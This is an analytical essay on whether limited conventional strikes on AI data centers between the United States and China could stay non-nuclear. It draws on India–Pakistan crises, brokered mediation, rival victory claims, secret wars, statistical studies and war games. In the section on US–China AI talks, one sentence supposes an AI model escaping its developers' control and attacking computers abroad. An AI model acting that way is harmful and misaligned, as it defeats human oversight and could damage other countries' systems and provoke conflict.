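Bruce Sugden's *Nuclear Operations and Counter-Homeland Conventional Warfare* (Texas National Security Review, 2021) examines how the United States, Russia and China might come to bomb each other's homelands without nuclear weapons. Sugden, an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses, builds his argument on firebreaks, which are limits distinct enough for both sides to recognize. Some states may consider the nuclear firebreak crossed by any nuclear explosion, while others may define it by effects, so that a very small nuclear weapon used on a battlefield might not cross it.

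He then sets out what a state would do under each view of the firebreak, depending on whether it thinks its enemy would be quick or slow to use nuclear weapons. Whichever view it holds, a state launches conventional strikes on the enemy's homeland if it thinks the enemy would be slow to go nuclear, and doesn't if it expects a quick nuclear response. The decision thus depends on an estimate of the enemy's nuclear threshold, which states often keep vague on purpose.

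Sugden argues that, under the stability–instability paradox, once great powers have accurate long-range conventional weapons, secure nuclear arsenals could make it look safer to bomb each other's homelands, not just to fight on the periphery. He limits this to attacks that the victim does not see as a threat to its existence. He finds some evidence that officials in all three countries think such limited strikes need not go nuclear. They may be right, or they may all be overconfident.

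He identifies three kinds of strike that might bring a nuclear response anyway:

1. Strikes on nuclear forces or on the means of commanding them.
2. Strikes on early-warning systems, some of which also serve conventional forces.
3. Strikes that cause social upheaval or a steep and lasting economic decline, even if the attacker did not intend it.

The framework comes from doctrine, weapons programs and published military writing, because no great power has made such a strike on another since 1945. Sugden calls it preliminary. He expects strikes on the homeland to grow out of a regional war that has reached a stalemate or threatens to drag on. By then both sides would have learned something about each other's limits, whereas a peacetime attack on a data center would come before they had.

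### Where a data center falls

A remote data center has some features of a safe target. It is not a nuclear base or a warning radar, so it avoids the first two of Sugden's triggers unless the military runs part of its command system there. At night it may hold only a few dozen people. If it is isolated in a desert, a missile heading toward it would threaten no city or missile silo, although the defender might not know where the missile is headed until late in its flight.

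Sugden lists, among the most familiar firebreaks, those between the homeland and the periphery, between military and civilian targets, and between conventional and nuclear weapons. A conventional strike on a commercial data center in the homeland crosses the first two at once and leaves only the third. In 2018 the United States expressly kept open the option of using nuclear weapons after a non-nuclear strategic attack on civilian infrastructure. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the time explained that this depended on whether an attack had "strategic consequence", and an attacker would choose a leading AI data center because destroying it would have that kind of consequence.

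By the definition used here, a leading AI data center is a strategic homeland target. It is more like the air bases attacked in 2025 than like Balakot, and it could be more important than either if its owner believes AI will decide the balance of power. A small facility that a country could easily replace would be less sensitive, but attacking it would achieve little.

An attacker might hope to establish a new limit, under which each side attacks only the other's data centers. This limit would rest on a difference in kind, as Schelling required, but it would be hard to keep because AI compute also depends on power stations and chip factories. If the attacker bombed a substation to stop a training run, its enemy could reasonably ask why the rest of the grid was off limits.

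AI data centers abroad may be less dangerous to attack than those in the homeland. Schelling describes a debate over whether to keep American missiles at sea, where an enemy might attack them without expecting the response that an attack on California would bring. A rival could likewise expect a weaker response to an attack on American-owned data centers in the Persian Gulf. If so, a company that builds its largest AI data centers overseas may make a rival more willing to attack them.

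## Outside mediators and how far the fighting went

When India and Pakistan fought in 1999, 2019 and 2025, American officials contacted both governments and pressed them to stop. If that pressure kept the fighting small, these clashes are a poor guide to a fight between the United States and China, because no stronger country could press either of them to stop.

### Brokered bargaining

Moeed Yusuf, who later became Pakistan's national security adviser, calls this kind of crisis "brokered bargaining" in *Brokering Peace in Nuclear Environments* (2018). He points out that Cold War theories of nuclear crises have only two actors, each threatening the other. He adds a third, a much stronger state whose main aim is to prevent nuclear war. Each rival tries to frighten its enemy, but it also wants the stronger state's support and would risk too much by defying it completely. The rivals also have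 some influence over the stronger state because it fears escalation, and they can get its attention by making the crisis look more dangerous.

An outside mediator such as the United States can reward restraint and threaten to punish defiance. It can also pass messages and vouch for promises between governments that do not trust each other. It can give a leader an excuse to stop fighting, because yielding to Washington is less humiliating than yielding to the enemy.

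The United States used several of these methods in the stand-off that followed the 2001 attack on India's parliament. In June 2002 the American diplomat Richard Armitage persuaded Pervez Musharraf, by then Pakistan's president, to promise to stop militants from crossing into Indian-held Kashmir. According to Sood, Armitage took the promise to Delhi and announced it publicly at India's request. The United States also put pressure on India by warning Americans against traveling there, which hurt the Indian economy.

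Yusuf tests his theory on that stand-off, the Kargil war and the 2008 Mumbai crisis. All three had American mediation and ended without large-scale war, so they can show how mediation works but not what would have happened without it.

### Clinton and Sharif, 1999

By early July 1999, India was retaking the heights above Kargil and Pakistan had little diplomatic support. The European Union and the G8 had called on Pakistan to respect the Line of Control. Even China had advised a return to the earlier positions, and the US Congress was considering a resolution to suspend international loans to Pakistan. Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif flew to Washington to ask President Clinton for help. They met for three hours on 4 July at Blair House, the president's guest house, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Senior Administration Official on President's Meeting* (1999).

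Clinton compared the situation to the Cuban missile crisis. He also had a statement ready for the evening news that put all the blame on Pakistan, according to a book extract in Outlook India's *Excerpts*. Sharif agreed to pull back. The *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif of Pakistan* (1999) promised "concrete steps" to restore the Line of Control but did not say who would take them. Clinton also promised to take a personal interest in relations between India and Pakistan, according to the Arms Control Association. This was a small concession, but Sharif needed something to show for withdrawing. Bruce Riedel, who was at the meeting, recalled that Sharif "wanted desperately" to find a way to withdraw "with some cover", Dawn reported.

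The meeting fits Yusuf's theory well, but it may not have changed who won. India was already winning and would probably have retaken the remaining posts without it, though with more deaths.

It is less clear that India would have stayed on its own side of the line while doing so. According to a history excerpted by ThePrint, the Clinton administration worried most about an Indian strike across the line, and Yusuf thinks India came "perilously close" to widening the war while Pakistan resisted American pressure. Clinton therefore probably shortened the war and may have prevented a larger one. The evidence that he shortened it is stronger, because Pakistan left some posts that India would otherwise have had to attack.

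The prospect of mediation may have restrained India well before Clinton met Sharif. Yusuf argues that India limited its response partly to keep foreign goodwill, so that other governments would make Pakistan withdraw. This goal could help explain Vajpayee's order not to cross the Line of Control, though its effect is hard to separate from that of fear of Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

India and Pakistan also talked directly during the war, with little success. Vajpayee and Sharif spoke by telephone on 24 and 28 May, and two private envoys carried messages between them. But Pakistani officials kept insisting that the intruders were militants, even after India had learned otherwise by intercepting calls between Musharraf, who then led the army, and another general. In June Pakistan's foreign minister came to Delhi and proposed a ceasefire. India refused to negotiate until the intruders had left.

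Mediation may have made direct talks harder. According to Yusuf, Pakistani participants believe that American sympathy for India led it to harden its position and abandon a serious bilateral effort to end the war.

### The night of the missile threats, 2019

In 2019 American officials spent much of their effort dealing with alarming reports from the Indian and Pakistani governments. On 27 February Pakistan's foreign secretary interrupted a briefing for the American, British and French ambassadors to say that India had moved a missile unit closer to the border. Pakistan's army chief told John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser, that India had been the first to deploy nuclear weapons. Indian officials told Mike Pompeo that Pakistan was preparing a nuclear attack.

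Sood considers American intervention critical to ending the crisis. But he also suspects that the two governments played up the nuclear danger to get Washington's attention. If he is right, they helped create the alarm that mediators had to calm because they hoped for mediation.

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also had influence, especially over Pakistan, because both had recently agreed to lend it billions of dollars. Abu Dhabi's crown prince, Mohammed bin Zayed, called both prime ministers on 28 February, the day Imran Khan announced that Pakistan would release the captured Indian pilot. A Saudi minister, Adel al-Jubeir, visited both countries in March, after the pilot had returned home. Gulf officials may have done more in private, but there is little public evidence to separate their influence from Washington's.

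Pakistan would probably have released the pilot without outside mediation, though perhaps not so soon. He was of little use as a prisoner, and sending him home let Khan appear magnanimous. It is harder to say whether either country would have fired missiles on the night of 27 February if nobody had intervened. Most of the evidence that mediation prevented this comes from the mediators, who had reason to credit their own efforts.

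India's raids after the 2016 attack at Uri ended without American involvement. An Indian general told his Pakistani counterpart directly that the operation was over. But Pakistan denied that the raids had happened, did not strike back, and had no captured pilot to bargain over, so a mediator would have had less to do.

### Two accounts of the 2025 ceasefire

On 8 May 2025, the day after India's first strikes, Vice President JD Vance called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business". He changed his mind within about a day, as Washington saw signs of further attacks and heard that Pakistan was planning a meeting of its nuclear command authority. On the evening of 9 May he phoned Modi and warned of a "dramatic escalation", according to Sood. India bombed Pakistan's air bases a few hours later.

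On 10 May Secretary of State Marco Rubio called Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, and then the two countries' foreign ministers. The ceasefire began at 5 p.m. Indian time. Before either government had announced it, Trump posted that they had agreed to it after "a long night of talks mediated by the US". Pakistan's prime minister thanked him, but India insisted that the two armies had settled it directly.

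Each government had a reason to prefer its own account. India has long rejected outside mediation over Kashmir, while Pakistan has usually welcomed it. Trump has repeatedly claimed credit for preventing a nuclear war. But the accounts are compatible, since American officials could have urged both sides to stop and left the two military operations chiefs to agree on the terms.

Clary writes in his Stimson Center study that the crisis ended with significant diplomacy, "primarily by the United States". Anil Chauhan, then head of India's armed forces, has since offered an explanation that gives the United States little credit. He said Pakistan asked for a ceasefire because it believed its own strikes had achieved their purpose, according to the Hindustan Times' *'Pakistan asked for ceasefire, we kept them waiting'* (2026). He also said India had more waves of strikes planned and, according to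 Business Today's *'We had not even executed half of our plans'* (2026), had not carried out even half of its plans.

If Chauhan is right, Pakistan might have sought a ceasefire without any call from Rubio, but the fighting could have gone much further if Pakistan had not sought one. His account warrants some caution because he was defending a campaign he had helped run. The journalist Sushant Singh writes in The Caravan's *A former chief of defence staff’s porous account of Operation Sindoor* that Chauhan largely repeated the official version and left important gaps.

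The fighting would probably have ended within days without American involvement, perhaps after another exchange against more sensitive targets. Vance's call did not prevent India's heaviest strikes, which is good evidence that American influence over India was limited. The ceasefire came within hours of Rubio's calls, which is the best evidence that the Americans made a difference. But Pakistan's military also tried to telephone India that morning, so the timing does not show which effort brought about the ceasefire.

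### The danger of expecting rescue

A government that expects a powerful outsider to stop a crisis in time may be readier to start one, just as insured people sometimes take more risks because someone else will pay for the damage. Economists call this problem moral hazard. Suppose that one crisis in five would grow into a major war without a mediator, and one in twenty with one. If leaders responded to the lower risk by starting four times as many crises, they could expect as many major wars as before.

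Yusuf finds signs of this in two of his three cases. Pakistan's generals started the Kargil operation partly because they wrongly expected outside support. In 2001 and 2002 India mobilized its whole army, also expecting support it did not get. Some Indians believed the United States would not let the war expand and could keep Pakistan from using nuclear weapons. American officials did not know that the Indian army had planned an all-out offensive, which Yusuf thinks could easily have crossed Pakistan's nuclear threshold.

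A mediator's behavior affects how serious the problem is. In 1999 Clinton refused to let Pakistan keep anything it had taken, and Pakistan has not tried to seize territory in this way since, though terrorist attacks and Indian reprisals have continued. Sood concludes that outside intervention has defused crises but failed to prevent new ones.

### Clashes without a broker

No outside power brokered an end to the fighting in 1969 or 2020. In 1969 the United States stayed neutral, and the Soviet and Chinese governments arranged their own talks, starting with Kosygin's meeting with Zhou at Beijing airport. The U.S. government influenced the crisis when the CIA director told reporters about the Soviet soundings, but it did not carry offers between the two sides or guarantee their promises.

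In May 2020, about three weeks before the deaths at Galwan, Trump publicly offered to mediate between India and China, and both declined. Russia hosted a meeting of their foreign ministers that September, but it was in no position to reward or punish China. Indian and Chinese generals and diplomats negotiated the withdrawals themselves.

Nuclear-armed states can therefore keep a clash limited without a mediator. But both disputes took a long time to calm down. China put its missiles on alert more than a month after the airport meeting, and the last stand-offs from 2020 ended only in 2024. The violence at Galwan was over by morning, so unlike in May 2025, nobody had to arrange a ceasefire while missiles were in the air. Mediators tend to get involved in the most dangerous crises, so comparing crises with and without them would probably understate how much they help.

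### No stronger power above the United States and China

Yusuf's theory depends on the broker being far stronger than either rival. He assumes that the United States is the world's only superpower and doubts that China can change this in the foreseeable future. Even if he is right, the theory offers no obvious broker when the United States is one of the rivals. China helped in 1999 by advising Pakistan to pull back, but here it would be the other rival.

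Weaker countries could still carry messages. Pakistan did this for the United States and China in 1971, before Henry Kissinger's secret visit to China. Singapore, Switzerland or one of the Gulf states might do it today. The UN secretary-general could also propose a ceasefire, which both sides might find easier to accept than one demanded by the enemy.

No outside mediator would have much leverage over the United States or China. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea supply chips or chipmaking machines that the AI industry needs, but an export ban would take months to do damage. All three also rely on American military support, so China would hardly consider them neutral. The Gulf states sell oil to China and host American data centers, which gives both governments reason to listen to them but not enough reason to do what they ask. Russia has a large nuclear arsenal, but the United States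 would not trust it to be impartial because it is China's partner. No country could threaten either side with anything like the loss of international loans that Pakistan faced in 1999.

This should at least reduce the moral hazard. An American or Chinese leader thinking about bombing a data center could not expect a stronger power to step in before the other side retaliated. That might discourage the strike, but it would make the fighting harder to stop if the strike went ahead.

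### Direct channels and the AI talks

Without a broker, the United States and China would have to deal with each other directly. They held a first round of official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, but the second did not take place as planned after Trump returned to office, according to Fudan University. In May 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a new dialogue (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

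If an AI model escaped its developers' control and attacked computers in the other country, a prompt warning through the AI channel might keep that country from treating the attack as deliberate sabotage. But in mid-November, public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

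The talks also do not appear to cover attacks on data centers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would share methods for testing models (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to remain a modest exchange on technical risks, without arms-control-style bargaining (*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). This may help the talks survive, but it would leave little room to negotiate limits on physical attacks.

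After Trump and Xi met again in November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such a rule might prevent an automated attack, but a limited strike on a data center would almost certainly be a human decision anyway.

The talks could also lapse again if relations worsen. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts consider the current thaw fragile, partly because of new American restrictions on AI chips.

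After a missile strike, a military hotline would be more useful than the AI channel, but only if the other side answered. China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

A hotline also cannot guarantee that the attacker will keep a promise to stop firing. In 2002 India could put some trust in Musharraf's promise because the United States had vouched for it and could punish him for breaking it. Nobody could do the same for an American or Chinese president. The attacker would have to make its promise believable through its own actions, such as sending its bombers and missile ships home in view of the other side's satellites.

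## Rival victory claims and ways to stop without losing face

A mediator can give a leader an excuse to stop fighting, and so can a claim of victory. Two governments can both tell their publics that they won, as long as neither public can easily check. Such claims are easier to make when the damage is unclear, when governments can hide their losses, and when each side has hit back before the fighting stops.

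### What each government told its public

In 2019 India said it had destroyed a militant camp and shot down a Pakistani F-16. Pakistan denied both claims, and each public could believe its own government's account. Pakistan also captured an Indian pilot, showed him drinking tea on video, and then sent him home.

However, uncertainty about the damage was not enough to end the fighting. Pakistan said the bombs had hit only trees, which would have allowed it to do nothing, but it struck back the next morning. In 2016, it had denied that India's raids took place and had not retaliated. It could not deny the 2019 strike, partly because its own military spokesman had been the first to announce that Indian aircraft had crossed the Line of Control.

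In 2025, India presented its campaign as proof that it could punish terrorism, while Pakistan said its deterrence had held and pointed to the Indian jets it had shot down. Both played down their losses and exaggerated their successes, according to Chatham House's *India–Pakistan ceasefire remains shaky, with relations unlikely to return to status quo*. India's military did not acknowledge losing aircraft until three weeks after the ceasefire, when the admission could no longer affect the fighting, and it did not say how many it had lost.

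BASIC concludes that the rival victory claims let both governments stop without appearing to back down, but finds no evidence that they were decisive. The order of events suggests that hitting back mattered more to Pakistan than having a success to claim. Pakistan could already say on 7 May that it had shot down Indian jets, but it kept fighting. Two days later its military spokesman rejected calls for calm, saying, "With the damages India did on our side, they should take a hit" (Stimson Center). Pakistan accepted a ceasefire on 10 May, after openly firing missiles at Indian bases and causing little visible damage. But India's strikes on Pakistani air bases and Rubio's telephone calls came within the same few hours, so the missiles may not have been the reason Pakistan agreed to stop.

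Pakistan denied making its earlier drone attacks, so they could not satisfy its public in this way. Clary reports that on 8 May some of Pakistan's elite complained privately that the government should have hit back the night before.

After the 2020 clash at Galwan, India announced its 20 deaths within a day, but China gave no figure for eight months. Hu Xijin, then editor of the state newspaper Global Times, wrote at the time that China did not want the two publics to compare numbers and become angrier. China's silence also let Indians believe that their soldiers had killed more men than they had lost. Modi played down the clash by telling opposition leaders that nobody had entered Indian territory or captured an Indian post, which left voters no lost ground to demand back.

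China's silence about its casualties at Galwan may have reduced the pressure for a second fight, but it cannot have ended the first, which was over by morning. The silence depended on censorship. After China finally announced four deaths, a court sentenced a blogger, Qiu Ziming, to eight months in prison for suggesting that the real number was higher.

### The wish to strike last

General Chauhan has said that a key principle of India's 2025 campaign was to deliver the final strike in any escalation (Hindustan Times' *‘Once the Pakistanis picked up the phone…’* (2026)). According to The Week, he did not want Pakistan to finish on a "winning note".

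If both sides insist on answering every attack, the fighting cannot stop. It could stop in 2025 because Pakistan was willing to let India strike last. Chauhan thinks Pakistan stopped because it believed its own strikes had worked, but he also says Pakistan struggled to find evidence that it had hit anything in India. If he is right about both, a mistaken belief helped to end the fighting.

India also made its first attack larger because it wanted a convincing victory. On 29 April 2025 Modi told his commanders that the operation must not fail and must produce evidence of the strikes, Chauhan recalled in The Pioneer's *Modi told forces to ‘teach Pakistan a big lesson’ after Pahalgam attack* (2026). The commanders worried that this evidence would be hard to get if they attacked in the dark. Modi may have demanded it because India had struggled to prove that it hit anything at Balakot.

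Modi also wanted the response to be substantial, so the defense minister, Rajnath Singh, insisted on adding the militant headquarters at Bahawalpur as a target. The chiefs had planned to use only drones, loitering munitions and artillery, none of which could reach Bahawalpur. Sushant Singh argues in The Caravan that without this change India would not have used its air force that night. India would then probably not have lost the jets that Pakistan still cites as proof that it won.

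### Secrets that rivals keep for each other

Austin Carson, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, studies how rivals hide military action to keep wars limited. His book *Secret Wars* (2018) describes how the Soviet Union secretly sent an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 personnel to fight in the air war over Korea. They took part in every major air battle from late 1950 until spring 1953, according to John Schuessler's review in H-Diplo's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020). U.S. intelligence soon found out, but the government kept it secret. The documents became public only about half a century later, according to Lawfare.

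Carson gives two reasons why a government might protect its enemy's secret. Publicity could lead hawks at home to demand retaliation. By staying silent, the government also signals that it wants to keep the war small, as the enemy does by hiding what it is doing. These signals can still work when the intervention is an "open secret", Carson's term for one that many people know about but the government responsible won't admit. He tested the theory on 16 interventions in the Spanish Civil War, Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, and by Schuessler's count it explained both the decision and the reasoning behind it in 12 of them.

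Several of the incidents described earlier fit this theory well. Pakistan denied the 2016 raids, Britain accepted Russia's story of a malfunction over the Black Sea, and Russia disowned the mercenaries at Khasham. The theory fits the competing victory claims of 2019 and 2025 less well, because India and Pakistan publicized each other's losses as widely as they could.

The main objection comes from Schuessler, who argues that governments fought secretly in Carson's cases because they could tolerate losing. When a defeat would be worse than a larger war, a government has little reason to hold back for the sake of secrecy. He therefore doubts that the theory would apply to a US-China war over Taiwan. *Secret Wars*, a review of the book in the Naval War College Review, similarly objects that a government's political aims influence its actions more than its wish to keep a conflict limited does.

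Carson replies that retaliation can lead to a larger war that neither side intended, so leaders look for ways to regain control. This explains why they would value secrecy, but it does not show that they would stay quiet about losing something vital.

Another reviewer, Jessica Weeks, points out that a leader who responds secretly may look weak to voters. Carson accepts this and suggests it may be why some governments combine secret operations with open ones, as President Lyndon Johnson did in Laos and Vietnam.

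### Does a false victory make the next war likelier?

Many political scientists think wars end when the two sides come to agree on which is stronger. If both sides think they won, they still disagree about this, which could cause another war. A year after the 2025 clash, Pakistan's military spokesman said his country had shown only "10 percent" of its military potential (Pakistan Link). Chauhan has similarly boasted about India's unused plans. In October 2026 Rajnath Singh threatened a larger attack if terrorism continued (Open Magazine, *Rajnath Singh warns Pakistan of a bigger strike if terror attacks continue*, 2026). Both countries thus seem to expect that they would do better next time. Dawn's *After the crisis*, a Pakistani commentary, warns that such conflicting lessons increase the risk of miscalculation, but also asserts that another attack could harm India even more.

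BASIC describes the danger as a "commitment trap", in which leaders who have boasted of one victory may feel they have to match or exceed it in the next crisis. One BASIC interviewee predicted that the next confrontation "will not start from zero" but from where the two countries stopped on 10 May.

The record gives this argument some support. India and Pakistan both claimed victory in 2019, and their next clash, in 2025, was much larger. Pakistan plainly lost at Kargil and has not tried to seize territory that way again. But India also had better weapons in 2025 than in 2019, which could explain much of the difference in scale between those two clashes.

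Some evidence also goes against the argument. Leaders usually know more about their losses than they admit, and Clary expects the toll of the 2025 fighting to make both governments somewhat more cautious for a while. In November 2025 a car bomb killed more than a dozen people near the Red Fort in Delhi. India did not attack Pakistan, although officials had said after the May fighting that India would treat future terrorism as an act of war. The Indian government was slower to blame Pakistan than it had been after Pahalgam, which may have made restraint easier.

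A clear defeat can also cause trouble later. Pakistan lost half its country in 1971, when Bangladesh became independent, and began its nuclear weapons program within weeks. The victory claims of 2019 and 2025 probably did little to prevent the next clash, but they probably made it easier to stop fighting, which has some value when the alternative is another night of missile strikes.

### The visibility of a destroyed data center

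A government would find it hard to hide the loss of a large data center. Commercial satellite images showed within a day that buildings at Balakot were still standing, and they would just as easily show a burned-out building hundreds of meters long. If the site also served customers, they would notice the loss, as Yandex's customers did.

Satellites can't show whether the chips inside a struck facility still work, and the condition of Yandex's supercomputers stayed unclear after the attacks. This uncertainty might help the victim, which could say that its most valuable machines had survived or that it had copies of its models elsewhere. But the attacker might believe these claims too, and strike again to make sure.

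The attacker would also need to do real damage, whereas India could call Balakot a success even if every bomb missed. The attacker could make the victim's position less humiliating by not boasting about a successful strike, but everyone would still see the damage.

Judging by Pakistan's behavior in 2019 and 2025, the victim would probably want to hit back openly before stopping. Hitting one of the attacker's own data centers might let both governments claim to have won, but it could also undo what the attacker had gained. Suppose the leading country has ten units of compute and its rival has six. The rival destroys three units, and the leader destroys three in return. The leader now has seven units to the rival's three, up from about 1.7 times the rival's compute to 2.3 times. A rival that attacked because it was falling behind would have a strong reason to attack again.

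### Why the loss might be easier to play down

Some features of data centers would make restraint easier. A strike at night might kill few people or none. India's attacks in 2016, 2019 and 2025 all followed killings that outraged its public, and a wrecked building would probably cause less anger than dozens of deaths. The public would also notice less if the site only trained AI models and served no users.

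Private ownership of the facility could also help a government stop without losing face. A president could describe the strike as an attack on a company's property, promise to help the company rebuild and respond with sanctions. The company would have its own reasons to reassure customers and investors. Sberbank offered such reassurance after the attack on its unfinished data center.

Hiding the damage from a strike would probably be harder in the United States than in China. Publicly traded American companies generally have to tell investors promptly about a major loss, and journalists would report the strike anyway. China's government could censor the news at home, as it did with its soldiers' deaths at Galwan, though foreigners would still see satellite images.

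A reassuring story also protects a leader only from public anger. If the leader privately believes the country has just lost its chance to keep up in AI, playing down the loss does not restore that chance. Schuessler's objection to Carson applies here, since governments find it easiest to stay quiet about losses they can tolerate.

Covert sabotage would fit Carson's theory much better than a missile strike. If a fire or a software fault ruined a training run, the victim's government might work out who was responsible and say nothing in public. Its rival would still have sent the warning that MAIM requires, and neither leader would face public demands for retaliation.

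## Statistical studies, war games and survey experiments

Historians have only five main clashes to study, so they struggle to tell which of several possible causes kept the fighting limited. Their choice of cases can also mislead. Most case studies of the stability–instability paradox cover the US–Soviet or India–Pakistan rivalry, and Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, suspect that scholars chose these because they seem to fit the theory. Other researchers have looked for more evidence by comparing every pair of states, or by putting people and AI models into invented crises.

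### Pairs of states, year by year

In the usual statistical study, each observation is a pair of countries in a given year, such as India and Pakistan in 1999. The researcher records whether the two had a military dispute or a war that year and whether each had nuclear weapons. The data also include other factors that affect conflict, such as distance, alliances and relative strength. A statistical model then uses these characteristics to estimate the probability of conflict, as *Dyadic Models of Conflict* explains.

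Rauchhaus (2009) compared pairs of states in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* and found support for both parts of the stability-instability paradox. When both states had nuclear weapons, war between them was much less likely, but they took more risks in smaller disputes. When only one had nuclear weapons, disputes and wars were both more likely.

Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller re-ran his analysis in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015) and reported that pairs of nuclear-armed states are not significantly less likely to fight wars, and not significantly more or less belligerent in small disputes. Earlier work had implied that such pairs were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war. In a blog post for the London School of Economics, Bell and Miller (2013) attributed that overestimate to a computational error.

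They also pointed out that nuclear-armed states have other reasons not to fight each other, since most are far apart and even a conventional war between great powers is very destructive. The apparent rise in small disputes disappeared once they accounted for how often each pair had fought before both had nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan, for example, had already fought several wars by then.

### One war in a thousand pair-years

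Bailo and Goldsmith's data help explain how results can differ so much. They cover 167 countries from 1954 to 2010, but only 1,115 of the 566,221 pair-years involve two nuclear-armed states. The conflict score below is zero in a year without a dispute and rises with the seriousness of the fighting and the number of deaths.

| Pair | Pair-years | Average conflict score |
|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 21 | 3.54 |
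| United States–China | 47 | 1.09 |
| United States–Soviet Union/Russia | 57 | 1.00 |
| United States–Pakistan | 21 | 0.93 |
| Soviet Union/Russia–China | 47 | 0.80 |
| All 44 nuclear-armed pairs | 1,115 | 0.25 |
| Pairs with one nuclear-armed state | 51,484 | 0.04 |
| Pairs with none | 513,622 | 0.01 |

By these figures, five pairs account for more than 80 percent of all the conflict between nuclear-armed states, while 25 of the 44 pairs had none. Findings about nuclear-armed pairs in general therefore mostly reflect five rivalries. The high average also doesn't mean that nuclear weapons cause conflict, because states with dangerous enemies have more reason to build them, and many pairs without nuclear weapons, such as Tanzania and Turkey, have little to fight about.

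There is even less evidence on wars. Researchers commonly count a conflict as a war once 1,000 people have died in battle, and Kargil is the only clash between nuclear-armed states in those years generally thought to have reached that number. India counted 471 of its soldiers killed. If Pakistan lost fewer than 529, rather than the 700 or more that Indian sources claim, the data would contain no wars between nuclear-armed states.

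Even if Kargil counts, one war in 1,115 pair-years is too little evidence to estimate the underlying risk precisely. If each pair-year were an independent test, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from one war in about 200 pair-years to one in about 44,000. Bell and Miller found no significant reduction in wars, but this does not show that nuclear weapons fail to prevent them, because the record is too short to rule out even a large effect.

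The political scientist Matthew Kroenig has argued that the state with more nuclear weapons tends to win a nuclear crisis. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, whose work Bell and Miller mention, find that nuclear weapons do little to help states coerce others. Higgins et al. found in *Survivability Not Superiority* that the case for superiority depends heavily on how researchers code the crises and which statistical model they choose. In their own analysis, they found that the winners tended to have nuclear forces that could survive a first strike and retaliate, but they warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few crises.

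Even recording who won a clash can be difficult. India and Pakistan each claimed victory in 2019 and 2025, so a researcher would have to decide who won each clash before looking for a pattern.

### Comparing rivals with rivals

Bailo and Goldsmith think studies of all pairs of states address the wrong question, since they give Botswana and Costa Rica as much weight as India and Pakistan. They instead studied three rivalries and compared each with a weighted mix of other pairs that had a similar record of conflict before both rivals had nuclear weapons. They used this mix to estimate how much the rivals would have fought if one of them had never acquired nuclear weapons.

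Only India and Pakistan fought more than their twin. China and India did not, and neither did the United States and North Korea. Bailo and Goldsmith explain the difference with a model by the political scientist Robert Powell, in which a state that uses more force is more likely to win a limited fight but also more likely to start a nuclear war. This danger helps a weaker state that cares more about the dispute, because its stronger rival will be reluctant to use its full strength. The model fits Pakistan's behavior over Kashmir and Kapur's reading of the same history. China and India both cared less about their border. The model should also have fitted North Korea, but the data cover only a few years after its first nuclear test.

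The Soviet Union and China had too short a record before the bomb for this method. Conflict between them rose after China's first nuclear test in 1964, as the paradox would predict, but after two decades it fell back to roughly its level before 1949. A study of only the years around 1969 might therefore have overstated the role of nuclear weapons in the conflict.

A state that is falling behind in AI could resemble the weaker but more determined challenger in Powell's model. If so, the model gives a reason to expect that state to attack, but not to expect the attack to stay limited.

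Other studies also suggest that the form of conflict matters. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) compares pairs of nuclear-armed states and finds more disputes where neither side has much incentive to launch a nuclear first strike. *Nuclear weapons as shields* (Beardsley and Asal 2009) finds that opponents of nuclear-armed states were slower to turn to violence in crises between 1945 and 2000, but that nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred.

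The newest of these studies, *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan 2026), finds that pairs of nuclear-armed states are significantly more likely to fight indirectly. Atwell and Logan argue that earlier results conflicted because researchers had overlooked such fighting. The finding fits Russia's conduct toward NATO states and Delaney's expectation that China would try sabotage before missiles.

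Like the case histories, these studies indicate that nuclear-armed rivals do fight but rarely go to war. They provide little evidence about a bounded strike, because they mostly measure how seriously two states fought and how many people died, rather than which targets were hit. A missile that destroyed a data center at night might kill few people and so score lower than the brawl at Galwan.

### A lost drone and a lost crew

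A war game lets a researcher specify the target and change one detail of the crisis. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams acting as American military planners. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally, and each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response. Four teams were told that they had lost a Predator drone, and the other three that they had lost a crewed plane and the four people on board.

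None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike, while all three of the others did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, shows of force and fighter escorts for later flights. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one concluded. Seven teams is a small sample, but this split would be unlikely by chance. If three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes whatever they had lost, the chance that those three would be the teams with a dead crew was only 1 in 35.

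Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American military officers, who chose from five responses that ranged from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. They favored milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane, even if the pilot survived.

Real events fit this pattern. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, a month before it shot down the Russian bomber, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. In 2019 Iran shot down an American drone worth $130 million. The United States responded with a cyberattack, and President Trump said it would have made a "big, big difference" if anyone had been on board.

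Some of the restraint that players showed after losing a drone would probably carry over to a strike on a nearly empty data center, since they were less angry when nobody had died. But they also thought the drone had little value. One called the Predator "a mostly disposable asset", which nobody would say of a leading AI data center. Even the teams that had lost only a drone worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks.

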